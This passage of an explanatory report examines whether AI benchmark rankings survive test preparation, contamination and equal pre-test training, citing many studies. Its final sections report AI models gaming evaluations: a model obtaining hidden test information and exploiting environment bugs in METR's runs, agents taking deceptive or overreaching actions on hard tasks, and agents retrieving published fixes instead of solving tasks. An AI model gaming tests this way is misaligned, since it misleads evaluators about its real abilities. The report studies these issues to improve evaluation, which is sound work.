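| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 990 | 90 | 22 |
| 99 | 99,900 | 900 | 0 |

Tune-before-test works very well if stronger models also learn faster, and reasonably well if all models learn at the same rate. If the weaker model learns faster, it eventually catches up through the shared training alone. That case violates the third assumption, and beyond 99 steps it also violates the first. One could also say that a model that ends up ahead after equal training was more capable all along, in which case "ability" means what a model can do after adaptation.

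### The Winogrande experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their assumptions on nine benchmarks. Their main example is Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained each of five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande's training questions for up to 3,000 steps, with eight questions per step. Then they fitted the learning curve to the results and calculated the smallest number of extra steps that would let any model overtake the one above it.

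Without shared training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking. After 500 shared steps, the largest model scored 91.0%, and the second largest would have needed an estimated 5,890 more steps to match it. After 3,000 shared steps, changing any place in the ranking would have taken 384,668 more steps.

The estimate of 384,668 steps extends the fitted curves to nearly 130 times the length of the longest training run, so a small error in a curve's slope could change it greatly. Even so, a figure one tenth as large would support the same conclusion about this group of models.

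The group is unusual, though. Chen and colleagues needed models of known ability to test the assumptions, so they used size as a stand-in for ability and stayed within one family, whose members had presumably had similar preparation, unlike competing models from different developers. The gaps between sizes were also large. On HellaSwag, another of the nine benchmarks, no amount of further training let a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so developers would have had no reason to race. Chen and colleagues report that their assumptions largely hold across the nine benchmarks, with a few anomalies, and they expect real competitors to be closer in ability than these models.

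They also estimate that, for the pair of Qwen models that is hardest to keep in order, about 4 steps of shared training would deter a developer who values the higher rank at 1,000 steps of training. But deterrence works only on preparation that a developer hasn't done yet. If one developer has already trained its model on similar questions for thousands of steps, 4 shared steps will hardly change its advantage. The evaluator would need enough shared training to make those thousands of steps matter little.

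### Noisy scores and unknown rivals

The model treats scores as exact, or as averages over many repetitions of the test. On a real leaderboard, luck decides the order of systems with close scores, and shared training can bring scores closer together. Suppose two systems gain equally from training, as in the middle column of the table (with β = 0.4 for both), and score 73% and 87% without it. After 99 shared steps, the weaker system needs 900 extra steps to catch up instead of 9, but the gap has shrunk from 14 points to about 3. As with equal preparation by developers, the ranking stays the same but becomes harder to detect. An evaluator who uses a lot of shared training may therefore need a longer or harder test.

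Noise can also make competition less intense, because a slightly higher score then slightly improves the chance of a higher rank rather than guaranteeing it. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) analyse a game in which developers try to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. They prove that a stable outcome exists if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough. If the chance of winning follows the S-shaped curve of item response theory (with *a* = 1) and investing *x* raises a model's level by *g* × log(1 + *x*), their condition holds whenever *g* is at most 1.

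In Raman and colleagues' game, developers invest in real capabilities, but the mathematics also applies to preparation for a test. If two developers gain equally from preparation and pay the same for it, both will prepare the same amount, because one more point changes the leader's chance of winning exactly as much as the runner-up's. The better model stays ahead, although both scores are inflated and both developers have spent money on preparation. Noise therefore weakens Chen and colleagues' claims that the race cannot settle without a change in the rules and that a stable outcome involves no private preparation.

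Raman and colleagues also studied data from LM Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. They found that the top of the field has become more crowded, while developers have kept their strengths in particular categories. Crowding makes it easier for developers to overtake one another, which supports Chen and colleagues' worry. The lasting strengths are harder to fit into a theoretical model that assumes a single ability, though Chen and colleagues say several abilities can be combined using weights that depend on the benchmark.

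Real developers also don't know exactly how good their rivals' unreleased models are, and they submit models at different times. A developer with a comfortable lead might keep preparing because it fears a rival's unreleased model, and another might give up too early. Chen and colleagues leave uncertainty about competitors to future work.

Developers' budgets differ too. Chen and colleagues show that the score function can account for such differences by treating cheaper preparation as more effective. But the third assumption must then hold for the combined function. If a rich developer with a weaker model pays a third as much per step as its rival, the 60 steps in the earlier example cost it only as much as 20 steps cost its rival. The stronger model's developer may then find 30 steps too expensive while its rival is willing to pay for 60, so the proof that a stable ranking is correct no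 longer applies.

### Different kinds of preparation

The model adds Δ and *e*, which treats a developer's private preparation and the evaluator's training as the same kind of thing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* provides evidence that they can differ a great deal. In its experiment, copies of one small mathematics model were each trained on 1,000 examples from one of four collections, and their accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. A developer with a better collection than the evaluator's might therefore keep a lead that further training on the evaluator's data would not remove. The evaluator's choice of data could also favour one developer over another.

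Many benchmarks don't have suitable training data. AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's official one consists largely of reading comprehension, while its test covers academic knowledge. For their study of 61 models, Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, which left 37. They excluded six of those because of anomalies during training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

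*Test-time RL alignment* proposes a method that needs only one example with a known answer. The evaluator first rewards the model for solving that example correctly, so that the model learns the format of the task. The evaluator then has the model answer each test question many times, without revealing the correct answer, and rewards the answer that most of its attempts produce. With a small model on GSM8K, this took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times as long for training on a conventional dataset.

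Rewarding agreement between attempts can easily go wrong. Without the experiment's first stage, one model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses on a medical diagnosis benchmark. The method also doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs can look quite different, and nobody has yet tried it on multi-step agent tasks. Many of the benchmarks that developers now compete on test programming or agents.

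Giving every model the same training before the test corrects for differences in how much they had already trained on the test task. But a model trained on the actual answers may keep most of its advantage after shared practice on other questions, because it can get full marks from memorised answers whatever its ability. Exploits like those BenchJack found would also still work after the shared training.

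### Models that outsiders cannot train

To use tune-before-test, an evaluator has to train every model on the leaderboard. Anyone can train a model whose weights are public, but evaluators can train a closed model only if its developer offers training as a service or cooperates in some other way. At least one large developer is withdrawing that service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never trained a model on its self-serve platform lost the option to start training jobs on 7 May 2026. Customers who had not recently used a model they had trained lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027.

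A developer could still run the shared training itself while the evaluator supervises, or give the evaluator private access to the model. A developer that expects to drop in the ranking has little reason to agree, so the evaluator would need leverage, such as a rule that excludes models from the leaderboard if they haven't had the shared training. That rule could backfire if the developers of the best-known models chose not to take part.

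Equal training can also remove differences that matter to users. *Test-time RL alignment* compared a mathematics model with versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In ordinary testing, those versions scored 27 points higher on average, but after equal training the gap nearly vanished. Versions trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. The smaller gap better indicates whether the extra training created new reasoning ability, but people who use the models unchanged still get the 27-point difference.

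Similarly, on the medical benchmark, Google's MedGemma-3-4B scored 69.4% as released and 86% after preparation. Publishing both scores would help readers, but if customers and investors paid attention only to the as-released score, developers would have as much reason to inflate it as before.

### Spreading a test over many tasks

Evaluators can make undeserved leads harder to gain even if they can't train the models. For example, they can keep questions hidden, draw them at random, or combine many tasks in one leaderboard.

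*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a leaderboard with many datasets as an election in which each dataset votes for the models that do well on it. A developer that trains on a dataset is in effect bribing a voter. The paper calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. Before anyone has cheated, evaluators can use this number to compare how hard different leaderboards are to rig.

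Suppose a leaderboard averages 20 tasks, and training on a task's data adds 12 points on that task. Training on one task then raises the average by 0.6 points. A model 2 points behind the leader would need to train on four tasks to take the lead, and one 10 points behind would need to train on 17. As in Chen and colleagues' game, a close rival can overtake the leader with little effort.

Finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is computationally hard in the worst case. But the paper's calculations for specific leaderboards are exact, so a developer could presumably do them too.

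### Learning more by reacting less

For a stable outcome, Chen and colleagues require the cost of overtaking to be at least as large as the reward. Equal training raises the cost, but lowering the reward would also help. Chen and colleagues assume that the evaluator cannot lower it, because attention and sales come from other people. Those people can lower it by reacting less to scores. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) shows that someone who commits to reacting less to a score can learn more from it.

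Suppose model A would score 70 without special preparation and model B would score 60, but B's developer is much better at preparing models for tests. A large customer awards contracts partly by score. If it gives the score full weight, B's developer adds 20 points and A's adds none, so B leads by 80 to 70. If the customer reduces the weight to 0.4, extra points are worth less, so B's developer adds only 8. A then leads by 70 to 68, so the better model ranks first, although the customer relies less on the score.

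With a weight of zero, nobody would prepare and scores would reflect ability perfectly, but the customer would be ignoring them. The best weight is somewhere in between. In Frankel and Kartik's model,

score = ability + *w* × preparation skill

where *w* is the weight that the customer gives to the score. Suppose ability and preparation skill are unrelated and both have a variance of 1 across developers. The customer estimates each model's ability as *w* times its score (with everything measured from the average). The average squared error of that estimate is

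error = (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in ability, and the second is the loss from rewarding skill at preparing for the test.

| Weight on the score | How the customer arrives at it | Variation in scores due to ability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It expects nobody to prepare | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | It keeps adjusting to the latest scores | 68% | 0.32 |
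| 0.59 | It commits in advance to the best weight | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0 | It ignores the score | 100% | 1.00 |

A customer who starts with a weight of 1 finds that only half the variation in scores comes from ability, so the best weight is 0.5. Once the customer lowers the weight to 0.5, developers prepare less, the scores become more accurate, and the best weight rises to 0.8. The adjustments get smaller until the weight settles at 0.68, which is the best weight for the scores that result from it.

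The customer does better, however, with a weight of 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 hardly affects how well the customer uses the scores it has, because 0.68 is the best weight for those scores. But even a small reduction leads to less preparation, which makes the scores more accurate. In this example, a weight of 0.59 lowers the average error by about 9%. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be much larger if developers with weaker models tend to be better at preparing.

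Whether the customer gains by reacting less to scores depends on why the scores are uninformative. If preparing is always easier for developers with better AI systems, as in Spence's model, scores can separate the developers perfectly and the customer gains nothing by reacting less. The gain in the example comes from differences in preparation skill that are unrelated to ability. Frankel and Kartik also find a gain in a simple model where scores are less informative because many people reach the maximum.

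The conclusion can reverse if the customer values preparation skill itself. With the numbers in the example, this happens once that skill makes up more than 38% of what the customer is looking for. For instance, a company may care a lot about this skill if it wants the developer to adapt a model to its work. The conclusion can also reverse if the customer wants to encourage preparation, perhaps because it improves the model's work as well as its score.

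### Who can commit to reacting less

Once the customer has reduced the weight it gives scores to 0.59, scores become more accurate, and the best weight for those scores is 0.74. The customer will then be tempted to use the higher weight. If developers expect the customer to give in, they will prepare more and the benefit will disappear. A government agency could make its promise more believable by writing the lower weight into its procurement rules.

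A small buyer gains nothing by relying less on benchmark scores, because developers won't change their plans for one contract. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about colleges that use admissions tests. Each college does best by using all the information in the results, even though the results would be more informative if all colleges relied on them less. Most buyers of AI systems are presumably in the same position, and only a very large buyer or a group acting together could change what developers do.

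An evaluator that publishes scores would gain nothing by halving every lead first, because readers who knew about this would double the leads again. It would do better to publish one combined score that gives less weight to benchmarks that are easy to prepare for. Frankel and Kartik expect the same principle to apply to credit scores, where the length of a person's credit history should count for relatively more than current borrowing if the history is harder to manipulate. The evaluator would have to withhold the separate results to keep readers from restoring the original weights, but buyers need those results if they want a model for one particular kind of work.

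## Does training for a test lift all systems equally?

Training for a test can reverse the ranking of systems unless developers all prepare equally. How evenly they have prepared therefore largely determines whether high scores still identify the better systems.

Suppose system A can answer 70% of a test's questions correctly without having seen any of them, and system B can answer 60%. Each gets 95% right among questions that were in its training data. If a system has seen a share *s* of the questions, picked at random, then

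score = 95*s* + accuracy on unseen questions × (1 − *s*)

| Share A saw | Share B saw | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 30% | 30% | 77.5 | 70.5 |
| 10% | 60% | 72.5 | 81 |

When both systems saw 30% of the test questions, A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7 because B had more wrong answers to correct. When A saw 10% and B saw 60%, B leads by 8.5 points.

The closer two systems are in ability, the less extra exposure the weaker one needs to catch up. If A has seen none of the questions, B, which can answer 60% of unseen questions, must have seen 29% of the test to match A's score. If B could answer 68%, it would need to have seen only 7%. A small leak can therefore reverse the ranking of two close systems, even if it could never lift a poor system to the top.

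Writers on contamination often fail to distinguish three claims: that test questions were in the training data, that they raised scores, and that they changed the ranking of systems. When systems A and B had both seen 30% of the questions in training, both scores rose, but the ranking stayed correct.

### Fresh copies of an old test

One way to look for inflation is to write new questions that match the old ones and see how far scores fall, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that gave 61 models equal training, did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

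The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. In 15 minutes, human testers solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. When other testers saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. A score of 80% on 1,205 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points, so chance could explain a drop of two points but not one of 8. Almost every size and release of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about as well as before.

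An 8-point difference in inflation is enough to reverse any smaller lead. Zhang and colleagues focused on the size of the drops rather than the ranking, but they found that several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard fell substantially. They also checked whether memorization explained the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. Another model's score dropped a lot, though there was little sign that it had been trained on the questions. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have indirectly taught it the right reasoning.

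*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) altered the numbers in existing GSM8K questions and counted logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. On the altered questions, the rate of logical errors was 6 points higher for Gemma 2 2B and 4 points higher for Mistral 7B. The difference was about 1 point for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, while Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini did slightly better on the altered questions. The range across models is again about 8 points, but Phi-3 Mini did well here even though its family did badly on GSM1k.

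Neither method can detect practice on the type of task. A model trained on thousands of school mathematics problems will do well on both old and new ones, so a small drop in score on the new ones is no evidence that its developer didn't prepare for the test.

### Models that remember the questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in a test and let them continue. A model that has never seen a question will rarely complete it word for word. The table shows the share of questions that each model completed exactly.

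| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 questions) | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

General skill at predicting how mathematics questions end would not easily explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results, because they fell to zero on the newer tests. The model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. So the questions were in Qwen's training data, and the two developers' models differed greatly in how much they had memorized.

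It is less clear how much this raised Qwen's score on the full questions, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized. The ranking of the two models may even be correct. Wu and colleagues also trained both on randomly generated arithmetic that neither could have seen before, and Qwen improved more, which they take as a sign that it is better at mathematics.

Their clearest example of a false comparison involves training methods rather than models. Other researchers had reported that Qwen's scores on MATH-500 rose even when they rewarded its answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, but on the new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved scores. They conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized.

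The best-known probe of larger commercial models is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from public code repositories, which many developers also use for training. For each task, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models over 15 turns: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Because GPT-5 had access to the original fix, another model checked that its prompts hadn't revealed too much.

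All three models reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini produced a task's description and the changed line of code from the task's identifier alone. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

OpenAI adds that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, partly because some tests require details that are missing from the task description. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a parameter from the software's release notes that was required by the tests but not included in the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If memory accounted for all of them, it would have added 6.2 points to the model's score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). But OpenAI doesn't attribute all 31 to memory, and it doesn't estimate the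 overall gain.

The audit is strong evidence that contamination exists at three developers and weaker evidence that it raises scores. It provides no evidence that contamination changed the ranking, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered. If the three models remembered about the same number, the ranking could be correct. The memory probe alone isn't enough to support OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement.

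### Reworded questions and related material

Developers usually search their training data for test questions and remove the matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) checked how much this misses in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They looked for "semantic duplicates", which are training items that pose the same problem as a test question in other words, or a more general problem with the same solution. They searched 1% of the text from the main stage of training and all of the data from later stages, then had a language model judge the closest matches.

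Every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran the filters that developers describe in their reports, the best one removed 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and the Olmo team has since removed those copies.

To measure how training on reworded test questions affects scores, researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of 125 questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. They then tested the models on another 125 MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the training set. Accuracy was 11.4 points higher than after training without the reworded questions for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B, and 9.9 points higher for Qwen3-8B. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose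 because the version trained without the reworded questions got worse during training.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this dose realistic because each question had 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, a rate they had estimated for MBPP. But they duplicated 125 questions at once, so one example in twenty came from a single benchmark, and they found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched. The effect also varied by benchmark. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one set of them lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which seems to reflect better programming ability more than familiarity with a test.

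They didn't test whether rankings changed, but three models with the same exposure gained almost the same amount, as defenders of rankings would hope. However, different developers are unlikely to have the same exposure to test material. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method of choosing training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples (about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), so the method can bring training closer to a test without copying any of it. By contrast, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) reports comparing all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, by both meaning and wording.

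Leaks may also favour weaker systems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that easy questions are more likely to end up in training data, while specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and share them less. In the Olmo 3 data, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate, which fits this argument. A strong system would have answered most of the easy questions anyway, so it has less to gain from seeing them.

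### Leaks added on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak directly by putting test questions into the training data themselves. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of four sizes from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks, repeating some more often than others.

| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 32 times | Seen 144 times |
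|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

On unseen questions, the largest model led the smallest by 10 points. This lead grew to 19 points on questions that all the models had seen four times, because larger models memorise more easily. Light, equal exposure therefore made the ranking clearer. After 144 repetitions, all four models scored 95% or 96%, so the test no longer separated them. Unequal exposure reverses the order, as in the example with A and B. The smallest model scored 57% on questions it had seen 12 times, while a model 13 times its size scored 52% on questions it had never seen.

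These models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, the amount a common rule recommends for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. Developers now often use at least ten times as much text, and further training can remove the effect of a leak. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in a longer training run for the smallest model. After further training on five times the recommended amount of clean text, they could no longer detect an effect on accuracy, even for questions that had been repeated 144 times. They also trained a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model on benchmark questions four times each, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

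*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment and found the same pattern, except that the effect of 144 repetitions remained statistically significant. *The Contamination Paradox* explains why researchers have found both large and negligible effects from leaks. Memorisation depends on the model's size and on the share of test questions in its training data, so the same leak matters less in a larger body of text. Two developers with identical leaks can therefore end up with scores inflated by different amounts.

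The advantage a model gets from leaked tests can return after it seems to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models with up to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests near the start. By the end, these models had almost no advantage over versions that hadn't seen the tests. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on clean data, as developers do before releasing a model, and an advantage of mostly 2 to 4 points returned. After supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, the models that had seen the leaked tests also did somewhat better on related tests that hadn't leaked, so part of that gain was probably real learning. The paper's margins of error don't include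 chance differences between training runs, which matter for effects this small.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that models trained on a test improved only by memorizing it. They trained models with up to 344 million parameters on text containing copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems and requires written solutions. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the score, while about 100 raised it close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on some questions helped with others. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models were so small that they could solve almost none of the problems without memorizing the solutions.

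Training on leaked test questions sometimes doesn't raise a model's score at all. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers found all of GSM8K in the model's training data, yet the model scored higher on GSM8K when trained without the leaked material. The report cites another team's explanation, that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether training on leaked benchmarks can substitute for better training. It compares three fine-tuned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on six science and mathematics benchmarks. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. The version trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of each benchmark averaged 53.3%, and the version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. The contaminated version still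 beat the 1.2-million-example version on two of the six benchmarks, including Minerva Math, where it scored 44.5% to 37.5%. A reader who saw only the Minerva Math scores would have picked the model with the lower average.

### Giving every model the same practice

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the effect of training on the test task by comparing a model that has seen three problems like those in GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may be able to follow a familiar pattern.

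In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much such practice distorts comparisons among 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the difference between the two generations was no longer statistically significant.

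They also reproduced the gap using only older models. They trained some of these models for the test, which created a difference much like the one between old and new models. When they then trained both groups, the difference disappeared.

Another experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer a model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage under this procedure. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the gap between newer and older models disappeared. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

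Equal practice also changed the ranking. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, with maximum moves of 21 and 16. Shuffling 56 models at random would move them by about 19 places on average, so the original rankings were still quite informative. Some of the movement probably came from models that had scored no better than guessing before the practice, since their original order meant nothing. But comparisons that people cared about changed too. For a given amount of computing, Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia models, but after equal practice none of the three families stood out.

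*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that equal preparation narrowed the gap between a mathematics model and the versions trained further for reasoning, and that the original model then beat several of those versions.

### Which claims the studies support

| Study | Test material in training data | Higher scores | Changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (GSM1k) | Indirect evidence | Up to 8 points, unevenly | Not tested |
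| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Not measured for the models as released | For training methods |
| OpenAI | Yes, at three developers | Examples, but no overall figure | No evidence |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Yes, mostly reworded | 10 to 11 points on MuSR | Not tested |
| *Olmo 3* | Yes, all of GSM8K | Not on GSM8K | Not tested |
| Bordt and colleagues | Added on purpose | Yes, but fades with training | Yes, if exposure is unequal |
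| Kocyigit and Yildirim | Added on purpose | Mostly 2 to 4 points after further training | Not tested |
| *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* | Added on purpose | 10.8 points on average | On two of six benchmarks |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Practice material, inferred | 7 points on MMLU, 19 on GSM8K | By 4.8 and 7.7 places on average |

Preparation clearly doesn't lift all systems equally. The best evidence that it changes the ranking of models already in use concerns ordinary practice, which breaks no rule and wouldn't show up in a search for leaked questions. That evidence comes from models with public weights, most of them small by current standards. The leading commercial models of 2024 scored hardly any lower on GSM1k, but this could be because they had little preparation, because all their developers trained them heavily for such tests,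 or because they were capable enough to do school mathematics without practice. To distinguish between these explanations, an evaluator would have to give commercial models the same practice, which requires their developers' cooperation.

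## Can evaluators tell real passes and failures from false ones?

Giving every model the same practice doesn't correct wrong verdicts. A false pass gives a system credit for a task it didn't do, while a false failure denies it credit for a task it did, or would have done if the test had worked properly. False passes mainly make a pass less informative, and false failures do the same for a failure.

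Wang and colleagues used their auditing agent, BenchJack, to show that many benchmarks allow false passes. False passes also occur in real runs, where evaluators have to decide whether a particular pass should count.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and runs the system on the same tasks. The system's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of finishing. METR estimates this by fitting an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. Suppose a system has a horizon of 8 hours, and difficulty rises by one unit each time the task length doubles. The system will then finish 73% of the tasks that take a person 4 hours and 27% of those that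 take 16.

When METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if, instead of solving the task, the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

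| How the cheating runs count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Not at all (dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The top of the last interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

A smaller example shows why each rule biases the estimate. Suppose a system attempts 20 long tasks. It solves 4 and fails 6 without cheating, and it cheats on the other 10. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 40% if the evaluator drops those runs. The evaluator wants to know how often the system would have succeeded without cheating. That rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the 10 tasks it cheated on it could have solved without cheating.

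Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest estimate, and counting it as success gives the highest. The lowest is right only if the system never cheats on a task it could do. Dropping the runs with cheating gives the right answer only if the system could have solved 40% of those tasks, the same share as of the others. That is unlikely if systems cheat when they are stuck, because the remaining runs would then be on easier tasks and the estimate would be too high. In a progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Any cheating that the evaluator misses counts as success under all three rules.

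METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest, and it was well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the cheating runs left no data at all for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones at software and research work, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. (Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review.)

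### Blocking the shortcut and testing again

Evaluators can sometimes block a shortcut and rerun the test to see what a system would have done without cheating. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports such an experiment at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The experiment used SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 programming tasks from real software projects. Programmers on those projects have already done the work, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the solution.

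Cursor had an auditing agent read one run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on each task. The agent judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history. When Cursor removed the history, blocked most internet access and repeated the test, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

We can use Jain's figures to compare METR's three rules with the result of retesting. The middle two rows are estimates from those figures.

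| Treatment of runs that retrieved the fix | Score of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 87% |
| Count them as failures | About 32% |
| Drop them | Between 75% and 95% |
| Block access and test again | 73% |

The range for dropping the runs is wide because Jain doesn't report how many runs retrieved the fix in both ways. Counting all the runs that retrieved the fix as failures gives less than half the score Opus 4.8 earned without access. If its other successes stayed the same, the model could solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had copied the fix.

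Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found something similar while repairing the benchmark. A leading model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the website that hosted the solutions, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). In both experiments the model may have remembered some solutions from training, which blocking the internet cannot prevent. But the model evidently copied even when it did not need to, so METR's standard rule could underestimate a model that takes shortcuts whenever they are available.

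Shortcuts also changed the gaps between models' scores. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, so its gap to Opus 4.8 grew from 12 points to 19. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 had led Opus 4.6 79.2% to 76.3%. With access blocked, it trailed 71.6% to 76.1%. Leads of this size could be partly luck, but the order reversed because Composer 2.5 lost 7.5 points while Opus 4.6 lost 0.3.

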